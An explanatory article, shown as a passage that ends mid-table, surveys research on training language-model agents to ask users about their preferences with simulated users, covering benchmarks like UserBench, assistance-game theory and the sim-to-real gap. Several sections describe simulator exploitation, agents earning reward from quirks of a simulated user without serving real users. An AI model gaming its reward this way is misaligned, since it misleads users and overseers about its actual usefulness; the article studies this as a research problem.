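# Training language-model agents to elicit user preferences: does practice with simulated users make them better collaborators?

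## What it means to train an agent to find out what a user wants

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks such as searching, writing code, filling in forms and making bookings. Preference elicitation means finding out what the user wants, usually by asking. Since 2025 several research groups have tried to teach agents this skill through practice conversations in which a second language model plays the user.

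Suppose a user writes, "Book me a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for the second week of March." The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information that the right result depends on. A task executor, an agent that acts on the request as worded, books the cheapest fare, which has a long layover, and a well-reviewed hotel near the airport. The request allows this, but the user has a meeting in the city centre soon after landing and would gladly have paid more for a direct flight. A collaborative agent, one that works out with the user what they want and adapts its work to the answer, asks one question before searching: whether anything on the trip has a fixed time. It learns of the meeting and books accordingly. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast using simulated travel bookings.

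Requests that leave out important information are common. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) ran an automatic classifier over 600 queries from real chatbot users. It marked more than 23% as missing an important factor that is hard to answer well without.

Agents in 2026 still often carry out tasks without finding out what the user wants. *AM-Bench* (2026) compared agents' work under full instructions with their work when part of the instructions was vague or missing. An unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because agents stopped to ask. An unclear constraint cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. This second failure is harder for a user to notice because the task comes back finished. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*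 (2026) removed requirements from tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, and gave agents a way to ask about them. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 62 episodes that it had passed with the full instructions, and it asked nothing in 59 of them.

### Why usual training favours the task executor

Chatbots learn much of their manner in a stage of training where annotators read a conversation and rank several candidates for the next reply. The model learns to write replies that rank high. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that this procedure teaches models to presume what the user wants instead of asking. The annotator has to compare a clarifying question with a complete answer, perhaps to the wrong question, and any benefit from the clarifying question comes a turn later, after the ranking. Herlihy and colleagues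 conjectured the same, and added that annotators may not know what the original user had in mind.

Zhang and colleagues tested a remedy in which the annotator, simulated in this case, answers the clarifying question and sees the reply that follows before ranking the responses. Ties go to the direct answer, so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly. This raised F1, a measure of how well the answers given match those that different users expected, by 4 to 5% across three base models. The gain is consistent with their suspicion that the old rankings contributed to the habit, but does not establish how much.

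Agents that use tools often learn from a different signal, which is whether they completed the task. For example, their code must pass its tests or their answer must match the key. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that the designers of existing task sets deliberately made each prompt self-contained and precise. On such tasks, asking the user a question uses up a step and cannot raise the score, because the prompt already contains everything the agent needs.

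How often a model asks the user questions can depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools and passes on its messages, as well as on its training. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) ran Codex-5.1-mini on underspecified instructions in two harnesses. The model asked the user something in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in the other.

### The parts of an elicitation environment

An elicitation environment is a training or test setting in which the agent must uncover hidden preferences to score well. It has a hidden intent (the goal or preferences the agent cannot see), a simulated user who knows that intent, the agent, and a scorer. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) built an unusually transparent environment around image generation.

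They start from a very detailed written description of a photograph. One language model splits it into separate details and attaches to each a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?". The program then hides between 1 and 15 of the details, favouring the important ones, and another model rewrites what remains as a natural request. The agent sees only this request. The simulated user is a language model with the whole description in front of it and instructions to answer only what the agent asks, never volunteering a detail. When the questions end, the agent writes its own description of the picture the user wants, and the scorer runs the checks for the hidden details against it. With *k* details hidden, the reward is

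*r* = (hidden details present in the agent's description) / *k*.

Reinforcement learning uses that number to change the agent's behaviour by trial and error. The agent tries, receives a score, and an algorithm makes the choices that led to high scores more likely next time. M R and colleagues have the agent hold 32 separate conversations about the same request and compare each reward with the average of the 32. If ten details are hidden and the average conversation recovers three, a conversation that recovers six gets a credit of 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3, and the algorithm raises the probability of everything the agent wrote in it. A conversation that recovers only one gets −0.2, and the algorithm lowers the probability of what the agent wrote. Most of the 32 conversations recover the details that anyone could guess from the request, so those details largely cancel out, and the remaining credit is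 mostly for asking good questions.

The agent here receives a trajectory score, one number for a whole conversation that doesn't show which question helped. Other designs use turn rewards, which credit each question or reply separately.

The scorer in this environment is a language model, which researchers call a judge. It receives a text and a question about it and returns a verdict. The question can be as simple as "Does this description mention a red car?" or as vague as how engaging a conversation is, which a judge in Microsoft's *CollabLLM* scores from 0 to 1. Training results can depend a good deal on what the judge rates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small question-asking model to help an agent serve simulated retail and airline customers. When they rewarded the model for questions that a judge rated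 as good, the agent completed 13.2% of its tasks, compared with 15.4% when it had no question-asking model.

### Why simulate the user

The most obvious reason to train with simulated users instead of people is cost. A training run by M R and colleagues takes up to 300 rounds of 8 requests, with 32 conversations per request, or 76,800 conversations. When they tested the result on people, 76 participants completed 456 test rounds at a median of 7.1 minutes each and were paid $12 an hour. If each training conversation took that long, a full run with people would need about 9,000 hours and $109,000 in wages, and researchers would have to pay again to try a different setting.

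Simulated users offer some things that paid human participants cannot. Comparing 32 conversations about one request requires a user who remembers none of the earlier ones. The score also depends on knowing exactly what the user left out. In their study with people, M R and colleagues could not compute the share of details recovered because nobody had a list of what each participant had failed to mention, so they instead measured how closely the results resembled the target picture and its description. An agent that learns by trial and error also makes mistakes, and Deng and colleagues note that hasty tool use can have effects a user cannot undo. If the user is simulated, a mistake such as booking a trip for the wrong week does no harm.

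The weakness of this training is that the agent learns what works on the simulated user. Deng and colleagues warn that if the simulator reveals the goal in reply to any generic question, the question-asker gets rewarded without learning to ask properly. This is simulator exploitation, which means gaining reward from quirks of the simulated user without serving the user's intent better. Their simulator therefore reveals information only when the question is specific and relevant.

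### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When researchers report that training made an agent a better collaborator, they may mean any of these:

- the agent asks more;
- the agent learns more of what the user wants;
- the result fits the user's intent better;
- the user is better off.

It is tempting to read each as evidence for the next. The measurements often refuse to cooperate.

Agents that ask the same number of questions can learn different amounts about what a user wants. In one test, M R and colleagues made an agent ask exactly one question per hidden detail, before and after training. It ended up with 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. The untrained agent got 14.8% by guessing when it asked no questions, so its questions had added rather little. A better agent also doesn't have to ask more questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a small model to ask about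 underspecified programming tasks, and the model matched GPT-5's performance with 41% fewer questions.

Asking questions can also fail to improve the result. Before any training, Deng and colleagues' question-asker stepped in an average of 4.2 times per task, but the agent's success rate was about the same with it (14.9%) as without it (15.4%). Even when an agent learns what a user prefers, it may not use that knowledge. Among the models that Qian and colleagues tested, the one that uncovered the most preferences did not pick the best bookings.

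A result can fit what the user wanted without leaving them better off, and this gap is the hardest to measure. Answering questions takes time and patience. In *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark that penalizes the model for each exchange, K2-Think V2 identified the right intent fairly often but still earned a strongly negative score because it took so many turns. Users also care how an agent works with them. Sun and colleagues trained an agent on vague programming requests and rewarded it only for task success. Its score for locating the right functions in the code rose from 38.59 to 56.77, but its score for respecting the user's wishes about the interaction, such as how many questions to ask and when, fell from 69.07 to 57.43.

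M R and colleagues' study with people had encouraging results in several of these respects. Participants answered fewer questions with the trained agent (2.81 a round, compared with 4.90), finished sooner, and got results closer to the target, but they read and wrote more words in total. The researchers did not claim that participants were more satisfied, and they acknowledge that similarity to a target picture cannot establish this.

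### From telephone dialogue to GATE

In the late 1990s, researchers building spoken-dialogue systems, such as programs that book flights over the phone, had to decide when the system should ask, when it should confirm, and when it should let the caller talk. Experts wrote these rules by hand. *A stochastic model of human-machine interaction for learning dialog strategies* (2000) treated the problem as optimisation. Its method estimates a model of the user from recorded dialogues, then trains a dialogue strategy on this simulated user by reinforcement learning. On an air-travel task, the algorithm learned a strategy similar to those that several research groups had designed by hand.

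Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006), in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, explained that recordings alone were not enough because the collections were far too small to cover the possible conversations and might not contain the best strategy. They also set out three requirements that the field still struggles to meet: a simulated user must respond as a real person might, vary enough to represent a whole population, and be consistent within a conversation, so that an impatient caller stays impatient.

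The practice of hiding the user's intent from the agent also dates from this period. *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2018) describes the best-known simulator, from 2007, which kept an "agenda", a stack of things the user still had to do. In *Investigation of Language Understanding Impact for Reinforcement Learning Based Dialogue Systems* (2017), the simulator begins each conversation by generating a goal that the agent does not know. The paper treats training on simulated users as a starting point, after which the agent would keep learning from real ones.

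These systems mostly collected facts that the caller had ready, such as a destination or a date. Language models made it possible to ask about vaguer things. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) introduced generative active task elicitation (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. In GATE, a language model interviews a person and then uses the transcript to predict that person's judgements. The aim is to minimise α × (effort for the user) + β × (mismatch between the prediction and the user's own judgement), where α and β weight the two terms.

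The GATE experiments gave each participant up to five minutes to convey their preferences, then compared how well GPT-4 could predict their judgments. The 388 human participants each used one method in one of three domains: which news articles they would like, when stealing a loaf of bread is morally acceptable, and which email addresses are well formed. In the GATE methods, GPT-4 made up examples for the person to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended ones. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and for the news articles some labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability of each answer. If it gave an 80% chance that a person would like an article, it scored 0.8 when the person did and 0.2 when the person did not. The researchers measured the rise in this score throughout the five minutes, so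 a method that learned early did better than one that caught up at the end.

Open-ended questions beat the alternatives for news and email and matched the written paragraph on the moral cases. People generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing. Each method had 20 to 30 people per domain, too few to detect small differences. GATE prompted GPT-4 to interview people but did not train it to interview them better.

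### The open question

Researchers have since combined the older work on simulated users with the newer work on agents that ask users what they want. It is not yet known whether practising with simulated users makes an agent better at serving real people, and no single kind of study can settle the question.

Researchers can use theory to work out when a question is worth asking and what an agent will learn from an incorrect user model. Training runs scored by simulated users are cheap and precise, but they measure only success with the simulator. Experiments with people directly test whether practice with simulated users makes agents better collaborators, but the samples are small and the researchers usually choose the tasks. In M R and colleagues' experiment, for example, participants could look at the target picture throughout, whereas a person planning a holiday may not know what they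 want until they see the options. Comparisons of simulated and real users provide evidence about the sim-to-real gap, the difference between an agent's performance with the simulator and with people. Experiments that change only the simulator can show whether its quirks shaped the agent. Records of deployed assistants cover real users with real stakes, but researchers have no list of those users' preferences to check the results against.

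## What theory says about asking, and about learning from the wrong user

Theorists usually use an assistance game to model an agent that helps someone without knowing what they want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the state of the world, both players' actions, and θ (theta), which represents what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

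The game needs no bonus for asking or explaining. The robot and the human receive the same reward, and both do better when the robot knows θ. This gives the robot a reason to ask and the human a reason to explain.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best behaviour in isolation is, in general, not the best behaviour with a robot watching. In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely and the robot learns nothing, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50, because 90 of one kind is worth only 45 on average. If the human makes whichever two items they value most and the robot sees two paperclips, it learns that θ is above 0.5. θ then averages 0.75, so 90 paperclips are worth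 67.5 on average. A human who takes the robot into account can do slightly better by making one of each when θ is close to 0.5. This gives up a little value now but leads the robot to make 50 of each.

Finding the best behaviour for both players at once is hard, so researchers often fix the human's behaviour and look for the agent's best response. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits Shah and colleagues (2020) with showing that this turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker cannot see part of the situation. An elicitation environment has this form. The simulated user supplies the fixed human behaviour, the hidden intent is θ, and the scorer computes the reward.

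Treating the human's behavior as fixed has two drawbacks. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which applies assistance games to conversation, notes that solving the POMDP gives optimal assistance "with respect to the user model". If that model is wrong, the assistance may be far from optimal for real users. A fixed simulator also doesn't learn to work with the agent as a person might. M R and colleagues' simulated user never volunteers a detail, although the human in an assistance game has good reason to do so.

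### What a question is worth

Decision theorists had worked out how to value a question well before this. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a method for advising pregnant women about prenatal tests. The tests detect chromosomal abnormalities but raise the risk of miscarriage, so the right choice depends on how a woman weighs the two. The model had 108 possible outcomes, too many to ask about one by one. The method therefore starts from a probability distribution over women's utilities (numbers for how good each outcome is), estimated from earlier interviews, and at each step chooses the question with the highest expected value of information.

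To define this, let *P* be the agent's current belief about the user and *U*(*P*) the expected utility of the best action under that belief. If the agent asks question *q* and receives response *r*, its belief becomes *P*ᵣ. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) gives the value in a compact form:

EVOI(*q*) = Σᵣ Pr(*r* | *q*) × *U*(*P*ᵣ) − *U*(*P*).

The value of a question is the utility the agent can expect after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers, minus the utility it can expect without asking. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer, the question has no value. This differs from measuring how much an answer reduces uncertainty, because an answer can be informative about a person's preferences without affecting the decision. The robot in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses the uncertainty measure,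 and stops asking when no question would provide enough information to justify asking it.

Chajewska and colleagues' program asked only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, when it used the looser of two stopping rules. Its recommendations then fell short of the best by 0.01 to 0.04 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. But these tests used utilities that earlier interviewers had recorded, so nobody actually answered the program's questions. The researchers point out that many people answer such questions inconsistently and that long interviews tire them.

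Their method also values one question at a time. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, showed how this can go wrong. Suppose six outcomes are arranged in a ring, and the user loves two neighbouring ones, but the agent doesn't know which. It can choose a safe option worth about 0.75, or one of six gambles, each of which delivers one of two neighbouring outcomes at random. The right gamble is worth about 0.95. A single question, such as whether the user loves outcome 1, leaves at least two possible pairs, and the best gamble is then worth about 0.725, less than the safe option. No single answer changes the decision, so the method gives every question a value of zero and the agent asks nothing. Yet if the answers were reliable, at most three questions would identify the pair and raise the expected value by 0.20. Boutilier deducts 0.02 per question, or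 0.06 for three.

A training scheme that rewards each question only for its immediate benefit has the same flaw. Scoring the whole trajectory avoids it, because the reward comes after the full series of questions.

### AssistanceZero, an assistant trained this way

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant on an assistance game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. Only the human can see the house plan, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Each time either player places or removes a block, they earn a point if the move is correct and lose a point if it is incorrect.

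An assistant trained with the basic form of PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, built about 0% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think the reward was too noisy, because it also depended on the human's moves and because even a sensible guess about the plan was often wrong. Early in training, the clearest signal was that touching blocks tended to lose points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

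Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from acting on it. A neural network predicts the plan and the human's next move from what has happened so far, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess, uses these predictions to choose the assistant's moves. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27% of the house, and the human placed or broke 158 blocks, compared with 200 when building alone.

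In a study, sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then in varying order alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert, and with a human expert. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They needed significantly fewer block moves with AssistanceZero than alone.

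So practice with a simulated human can produce an assistant that helps real people, at least in this game. The comparison with the imitating assistant is weaker evidence, because that assistant had only nine recorded sessions of an expert to learn from. The participants also had a plan to follow, and the assistant couldn't use language, only move, place blocks and break them. The closest it came to asking was to build the walls too high and then, when the person broke one block, remove the others.

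Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how the method could extend to language models. Messages would replace moves, one language model would play the human, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the hidden task. They expect this to encourage clarifying questions, because the reward depends on the whole conversation. But the assistant will learn to ask only to the extent that asking the simulated human increases its reward.

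### When asking pays in simulation but not in life

Suppose a user wants one of two things, each equally likely. The agent scores 1 if it delivers the right one and 0 otherwise. An agent that guesses scores 0.5 on average. A simulated user always answers clearly, and there is no penalty for asking, so an agent that asks scores 1. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.5.

Suppose, for illustration, that a real user quits with probability 0.1 when the agent asks a question, leaving the agent with a reward of 0. A user who stays gives a usable answer with probability 0.6, and otherwise the agent has to guess. The agent's expected reward with a user who stays is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Asking yields 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, minus a penalty for the user's time and patience. Asking beats guessing, which yields 0.5, only if that penalty is below 0.22.

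If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, an agent that learned from the simulator to ask earns 0.62, while a task executor earns 0.5. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.3, the agent that asks earns 0.42, and the user would have been better off with the task executor.

The simulator is most misleading when the agent already has a good idea of what the user wants. The table shows the results when one preference is more likely than the other.

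| Chance that the agent's best guess is right | Guess | Ask the simulated user | Ask the real user, before the cost of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Training with the simulated user would teach the agent to confirm things it is already nearly sure of, because asking that user helps until the agent is certain. With the real user, asking stops helping once the agent's guess is right about 84% of the time, even if questions carry no penalty.

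M R and colleagues put some of this into their simulator. One version of their simulated user will answer as many questions as there are hidden details, and another has limited patience. For their study with people, they chose the assistant trained with patient users. It asked a question at every turn, up to 15 times, and the participants decided when to stop. The assistant still produced a result after they stopped the questions, whereas a user who quits in the example above gets nothing.

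### How far a wrong simulator can mislead

The user's reply determines the situation the agent faces next, so for the agent, the user is part of the environment. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the user as the environment's transition function, the rule that gives the probability of each next state. It describes role-playing simulators, which are ordinary assistant models told to act as users, as nearly deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated.

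Training with a simulator swaps one transition function for another. A standard result, the simulation lemma, limits how much this can change an agent's score. It needs a measure of how much the simulated and real users differ. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event, such as "the reply names a date". Suppose this difference is at most *e* at every turn, whatever has happened in the conversation so far, and that the score for the whole conversation lies between 0 and 1. Then for a fixed agent, over *H* turns,

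| average score with real users − average score with simulated users | ≤ *H* × *e*.

To see why, imagine the agent talking to both users. As long as the two conversations are identical, we can pair the users' replies so that they differ with probability at most *e* at each turn. The chance that the conversations have diverged by the end is then at most *H* × *e*. Only conversations that diverge can get different scores, and those scores differ by at most 1, so the gap between the average scores is also at most *H* × *e*. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likewise bounds the gap first by the difference between whole trajectories and then by the errors at each step. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) proves a version for conversations with a simulated user.

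With *e* = 0.02 and five turns, an agent that scores 0.80 in simulation must score at least 0.70 with real users. With *e* = 0.1 and ten turns, the bound on the gap between the two scores is 1, so the real score could be anything from 0 to 1. Counting only the first divergence gives a somewhat tighter bound, 1 − (1 − *e*)ᴴ, which is 0.65 in the second case. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives the tightest bound for tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count for less.

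In the worked example, the simulated user always gives a usable answer and the real one does so with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so *e* is 0.46. Ignoring the penalty for asking, the agent that asks scores 1.00 in simulation and 0.72 in reality. The gap of 0.28 is smaller than the bound because the agent can still guess after an unusable answer. An agent that always guesses has no gap, since it never needs a reply. The simulator's error therefore depends on which agent is using it. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) makes this explicit in its version of the lemma, which averages the simulator's error over the situations the agent gets into.

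This matters for simulators built from recorded conversations, because training changes the agent. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) gives a small example. Users are equally likely to open with request A or request B. An accommodating agent satisfies 100% of users who make request A and 50% of those who make request B, so two thirds of its successful conversations begin with A. A stricter agent satisfies 50% of users who make request A and 10% of those who make request B, so five sixths of its successful conversations begin with A. A simulator that has perfectly learned the accommodating agent's conversations will still begin two thirds of successful conversations with A when used with the stricter agent, instead of the correct five sixths.

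### Why training finds the errors

The bound above applies to an agent chosen in advance, but training tries many strategies and keeps those that score best in simulation. A strategy can score well because it serves users or because the simulator overrates it, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Suppose a thousand strategies are all worth 0.5 to real users. The simulator scores 999 of them correctly and gives the last one 0.9, perhaps because the simulated user reveals everything in response to some odd phrase. The simulator's average error is 0.0004, but a thorough search for the highest score will pick the one strategy where the error is 0.4. Simulator exploitation can therefore arise even when the simulator is accurate for nearly every strategy.

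Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that researchers usually fit simulators to the wrong target. Standard methods minimise the average error in predicting what comes next, but the trained agent's performance depends on the worst error it can find and exploit. Dann and colleagues propose choosing the simulator that minimises the largest gap between any strategy's real and simulated value. In practice, a second learner looks for strategies that the simulator misjudges, and the simulator then learns to value those strategies more accurately.

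In their experiments on physical control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Doing the same for conversation would take a lot of work, because someone would have to find out how real people respond to each exploitative strategy. But under their target, a simulator can leave out anything that doesn't affect the value of any strategy. A simulated user might not need realistic typing errors, for example, but would need to lose patience when people do.

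An error does harm only if it changes which strategy wins. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) splits the loss in a useful way. Write *V* for a strategy's real value and *S* for its simulated value. Let *b* be the best strategy with real users and *w* the winner in simulation. Then

*V*(*b*) − *V*(*w*) = [*V*(*b*) − *S*(*b*)] + [*S*(*b*) − *S*(*w*)] + [*S*(*w*) − *V*(*w*)].

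The brackets contain, in order, how much the simulator underrates the best strategy, that strategy's simulated score minus the winner's (which is never positive), and how much the simulator overrates the winner. In the worked example with a cost of 0.3, guessing is best, but asking scores highest in simulation. The terms are 0, −0.5 and 0.58, so training on the simulator leaves the user 0.08 worse off. With a cost of 0.1, the simulator still overrates asking by 0.38, but the user loses nothing because asking is the best strategy. A simulator can also underrate asking. If the simulated user is too curt, questions look useless and training produces an agent that executes tasks without asking.

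Laidlaw and colleagues' work in Minecraft offers some evidence on which errors in simulated humans matter. They built eight simulated humans and trained an assistant with each. Two of the eight were trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. These two completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%, and the assistants trained with them did worst when paired with the other simulated humans. Simulated humans that imitated recordings of people predicted individual moves best, but their small errors accumulated. The best predictor had finished only 41% of the house after ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Adding some planning to that imitator made its predictions slightly worse but raised its progress to 75%, and assistants trained with this mixed kind of simulated human did best overall.

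The model that best predicted people's next move was therefore not the best training partner. But Laidlaw and colleagues made this comparison using only simulated humans. They tested only one of the eight assistants with real people, so the study cannot show how much worse the others would have done with them.

### What the theory takes for granted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game and Boutilier's model both assume that the user's preferences are fixed from the start. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* that the usual ways of inferring preferences can fail when people are still learning what they want.

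*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes the assumption of fixed preferences by letting them change from one round of a repeated game to the next. It gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for such games, though the assistant has to see how well each round went. It also proves fundamental limits on what the assistant can learn when preferences adapt to earlier play. An agent whose questions and suggestions influence what the user wants faces this harder case.

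The theory also usually assumes that the agent knows how the user behaves. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) observes that several earlier approaches give the assistant advance knowledge of everything except the reward that drives the human's behaviour, including biases. This is a strong assumption, and the agent needs such knowledge to interpret an answer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that how the agent should update its belief depends on the human's whole way of behaving, including what the human would have done if they had wanted something else.

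For example, suppose an agent asks whether a layover would be a problem, and the user replies, "Not really." If simulated users who mind never give this reply, the agent learns to treat it as proof that the user doesn't mind. But suppose that real people who don't mind say it 90% of the time, and that people who do mind say it 30% of the time, out of politeness. If users are equally likely to mind or not, the chance that this user doesn't mind is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, so the agent is overconfident even though it asked a sensible question.

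*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* makes its tests more realistic by giving the agent a model of the user that differs from the simulator it is tested with. This shows whether the agent can cope with a wrong model, but the researchers still choose the size and kind of error. They have to measure *e* for actual people because they cannot derive it.

If the simulated user were perfect, with *e* equal to zero, the agent's score would carry over to real people, but it might still be a poor measure of how well the agent serves them.

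## Environments that reward uncovering preferences: UserBench and UserRL

In 2025, researchers at Salesforce and the University of Illinois released two projects that several other groups have since built on. UserBench, released in July, tests whether an agent can find out what a traveller wants before booking a trip. UserRL, released in September, adds seven other kinds of task to UserBench's travel tasks and uses them all to train agents as well as test them.

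### How a UserBench conversation works

Each UserBench task is a trip that needs some combination of a flight, a hotel, an apartment, a rental car and a restaurant. Qian and colleagues collected 82 preferences a traveller might have about these, such as wanting a direct flight or a king-sized bed, and 902 ways of hinting at them. Each hint should make the preference clear without stating it. For example, someone who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is always packed and they like to keep transit time short.

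A program makes the tasks by combining preferences at random. A trip labelled "Travel-223" has three things to book, with two, two and three preferences respectively. The training set has 2,651 tasks and the test set has 471.

Every booking comes with a made-up database of 18 options. Three satisfy all of the user's preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are noise, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours and costs $1,000,000. The best option is the cheapest of the three suitable ones, after adding the price of any extras the user wants.

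The conversation opens with the basic facts of the trip and a remark that the budget is limited. In each of its 20 turns, the agent can either ask the user something, search the database, or answer by naming an option. A search works only if the agent gets the details of the trip right, and every fifth search fails with a system error.

GPT-4o plays the user. Whenever the agent sends a message, GPT-4o first sorts it into one of four types, which determines the reply:

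- If the agent asks a specific question about something the user has a preference on, the user hints at that preference.
- If the question is specific but the user has no preference on the matter, a stock reply says so.
- If the question is general, such as "Do you have any preferences for the car?", a stock reply asks for something more concrete.
- If the message isn't about preferences, the user gives a short, neutral reply.

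If the agent's message touches on several preferences, the user reveals only the most relevant one. If the agent goes three turns in a row without touching on any preference, the user volunteers one at random.

The benchmark score depends only on the bookings. The agent gets 1.0 for the best option, 0.8 for another suitable one and 0 for anything else, and the task's score is the average across bookings. An agent that finds the best flight and a suitable but more expensive hotel, and then picks the wrong restaurant, scores (1.0 + 0.8 + 0) / 3 = 0.6. In the main version of the test, the agent can name only one option per booking.

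In one of the published transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4 is booking a flight from Los Angeles to New York. After searching, it asks about connections, airlines, amenities and luggage in one message. The user answers only the question about connections, saying it doesn't mind them. Claude then asks about airlines, luggage and amenities together and gets the stock reply that its question is too vague. It asks about luggage alone, and the user has no preference. Asked about airlines alone, the user says it always feels well looked after by United. Claude then asks whether a shorter journey is worth paying more for, learns that it is, and picks the best flight.

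The airline question was hardly vaguer the first time. A real traveller could have answered all three questions in one reply, so an agent that learns from this user to ask one thing per message may waste people's time. In another transcript, DeepSeek-V3 asks how many people will be staying in an apartment in Austin. The simulated user has no preference on file about this and replies that it isn't sure, though most people renting an apartment for a trip would know.

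### The scores in 2025

Qian and colleagues tested eleven models. On average, the models' answers matched everything the user wanted only about 20% of the time. GPT-4o had the highest score, 0.329. Claude Sonnet 4 uncovered the most preferences through its own questions, but only 26.3% of them. The simulated user volunteered another 7.9%, and Claude scored 0.307.

These scores are low even compared with guessing. An agent that searched successfully, discarded the noise options and picked at random from the other 13 would score (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 13 = 0.20 on average. Five of the eleven models scored lower than that, and three more were barely above it.

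The models were much better at using the database than at talking to the user. GPT-4o's searches succeeded 82% of the time, while only 28% of its messages to the user addressed one of the user's preferences. When agents could name several options for each booking and only the best one counted, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.710. But the share of preferences the user revealed fell from 27.3% to 15.1%, so the higher score came from covering more options rather than from learning more about the user.

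Giving the agents more turns didn't consistently help, and some did worse. Longer conversations often became repetitive or wandered off topic. Removing wrong options from the database didn't help much either. With five wrong options per booking instead of ten, GPT-4o's score on a subset of the tasks rose from 0.340 to 0.360. The tasks were difficult mainly because of the number of preferences attached to a single booking. Agents did better when the same number of preferences was spread over more bookings. The researchers rarely saw an agent ask too much.

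### Newer models on the same kind of task

Scores for newer models are higher but hard to compare with earlier results. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.574 for Gemini 3 Flash on UserRL's version of the travel tasks. It also reports 0.596 for GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model that had scored 0.166 in UserBench and 0.098 in UserRL. Since the model is the same, the difference must come mostly from the set-up. In *InfoPO*, GPT-4o-mini also played the user, whereas GPT-4o did in the earlier tests.

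*ACCORD* (2026) makes the UserBench tasks harder. Its simulated user is flexible about some preferences, has others that no option can satisfy, and thinks of others only when the agent mentions something relevant, such as a meal on the flight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every preference in 21% of the travel tasks and GPT-5.1 in 6%. This standard is demanding because a task has about 11 preferences on average. On ordinary unstated preferences, the kind that UserBench tests, Claude satisfied 88% in the tasks it finished and GPT-5.1 satisfied 68%. Both models came out in 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents of late 2026.

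*ACCORD* also tried to fix the problem by telling agents to consider before each step whether they were unsure about the user's preferences and should ask. Claude's rate of satisfying every preference fell from 21% to 19%. Llama 3.1 70B, a weaker model, asked so many questions that it finished only 22.5% of its travel tasks, down from 95.7%. If instructions do so little, training is the natural next step.

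### UserRL's eight environments

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments around the three actions from UserBench. They trained agents in five and held out the other three to test whether what the agents learned would carry over to new tasks.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Use | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
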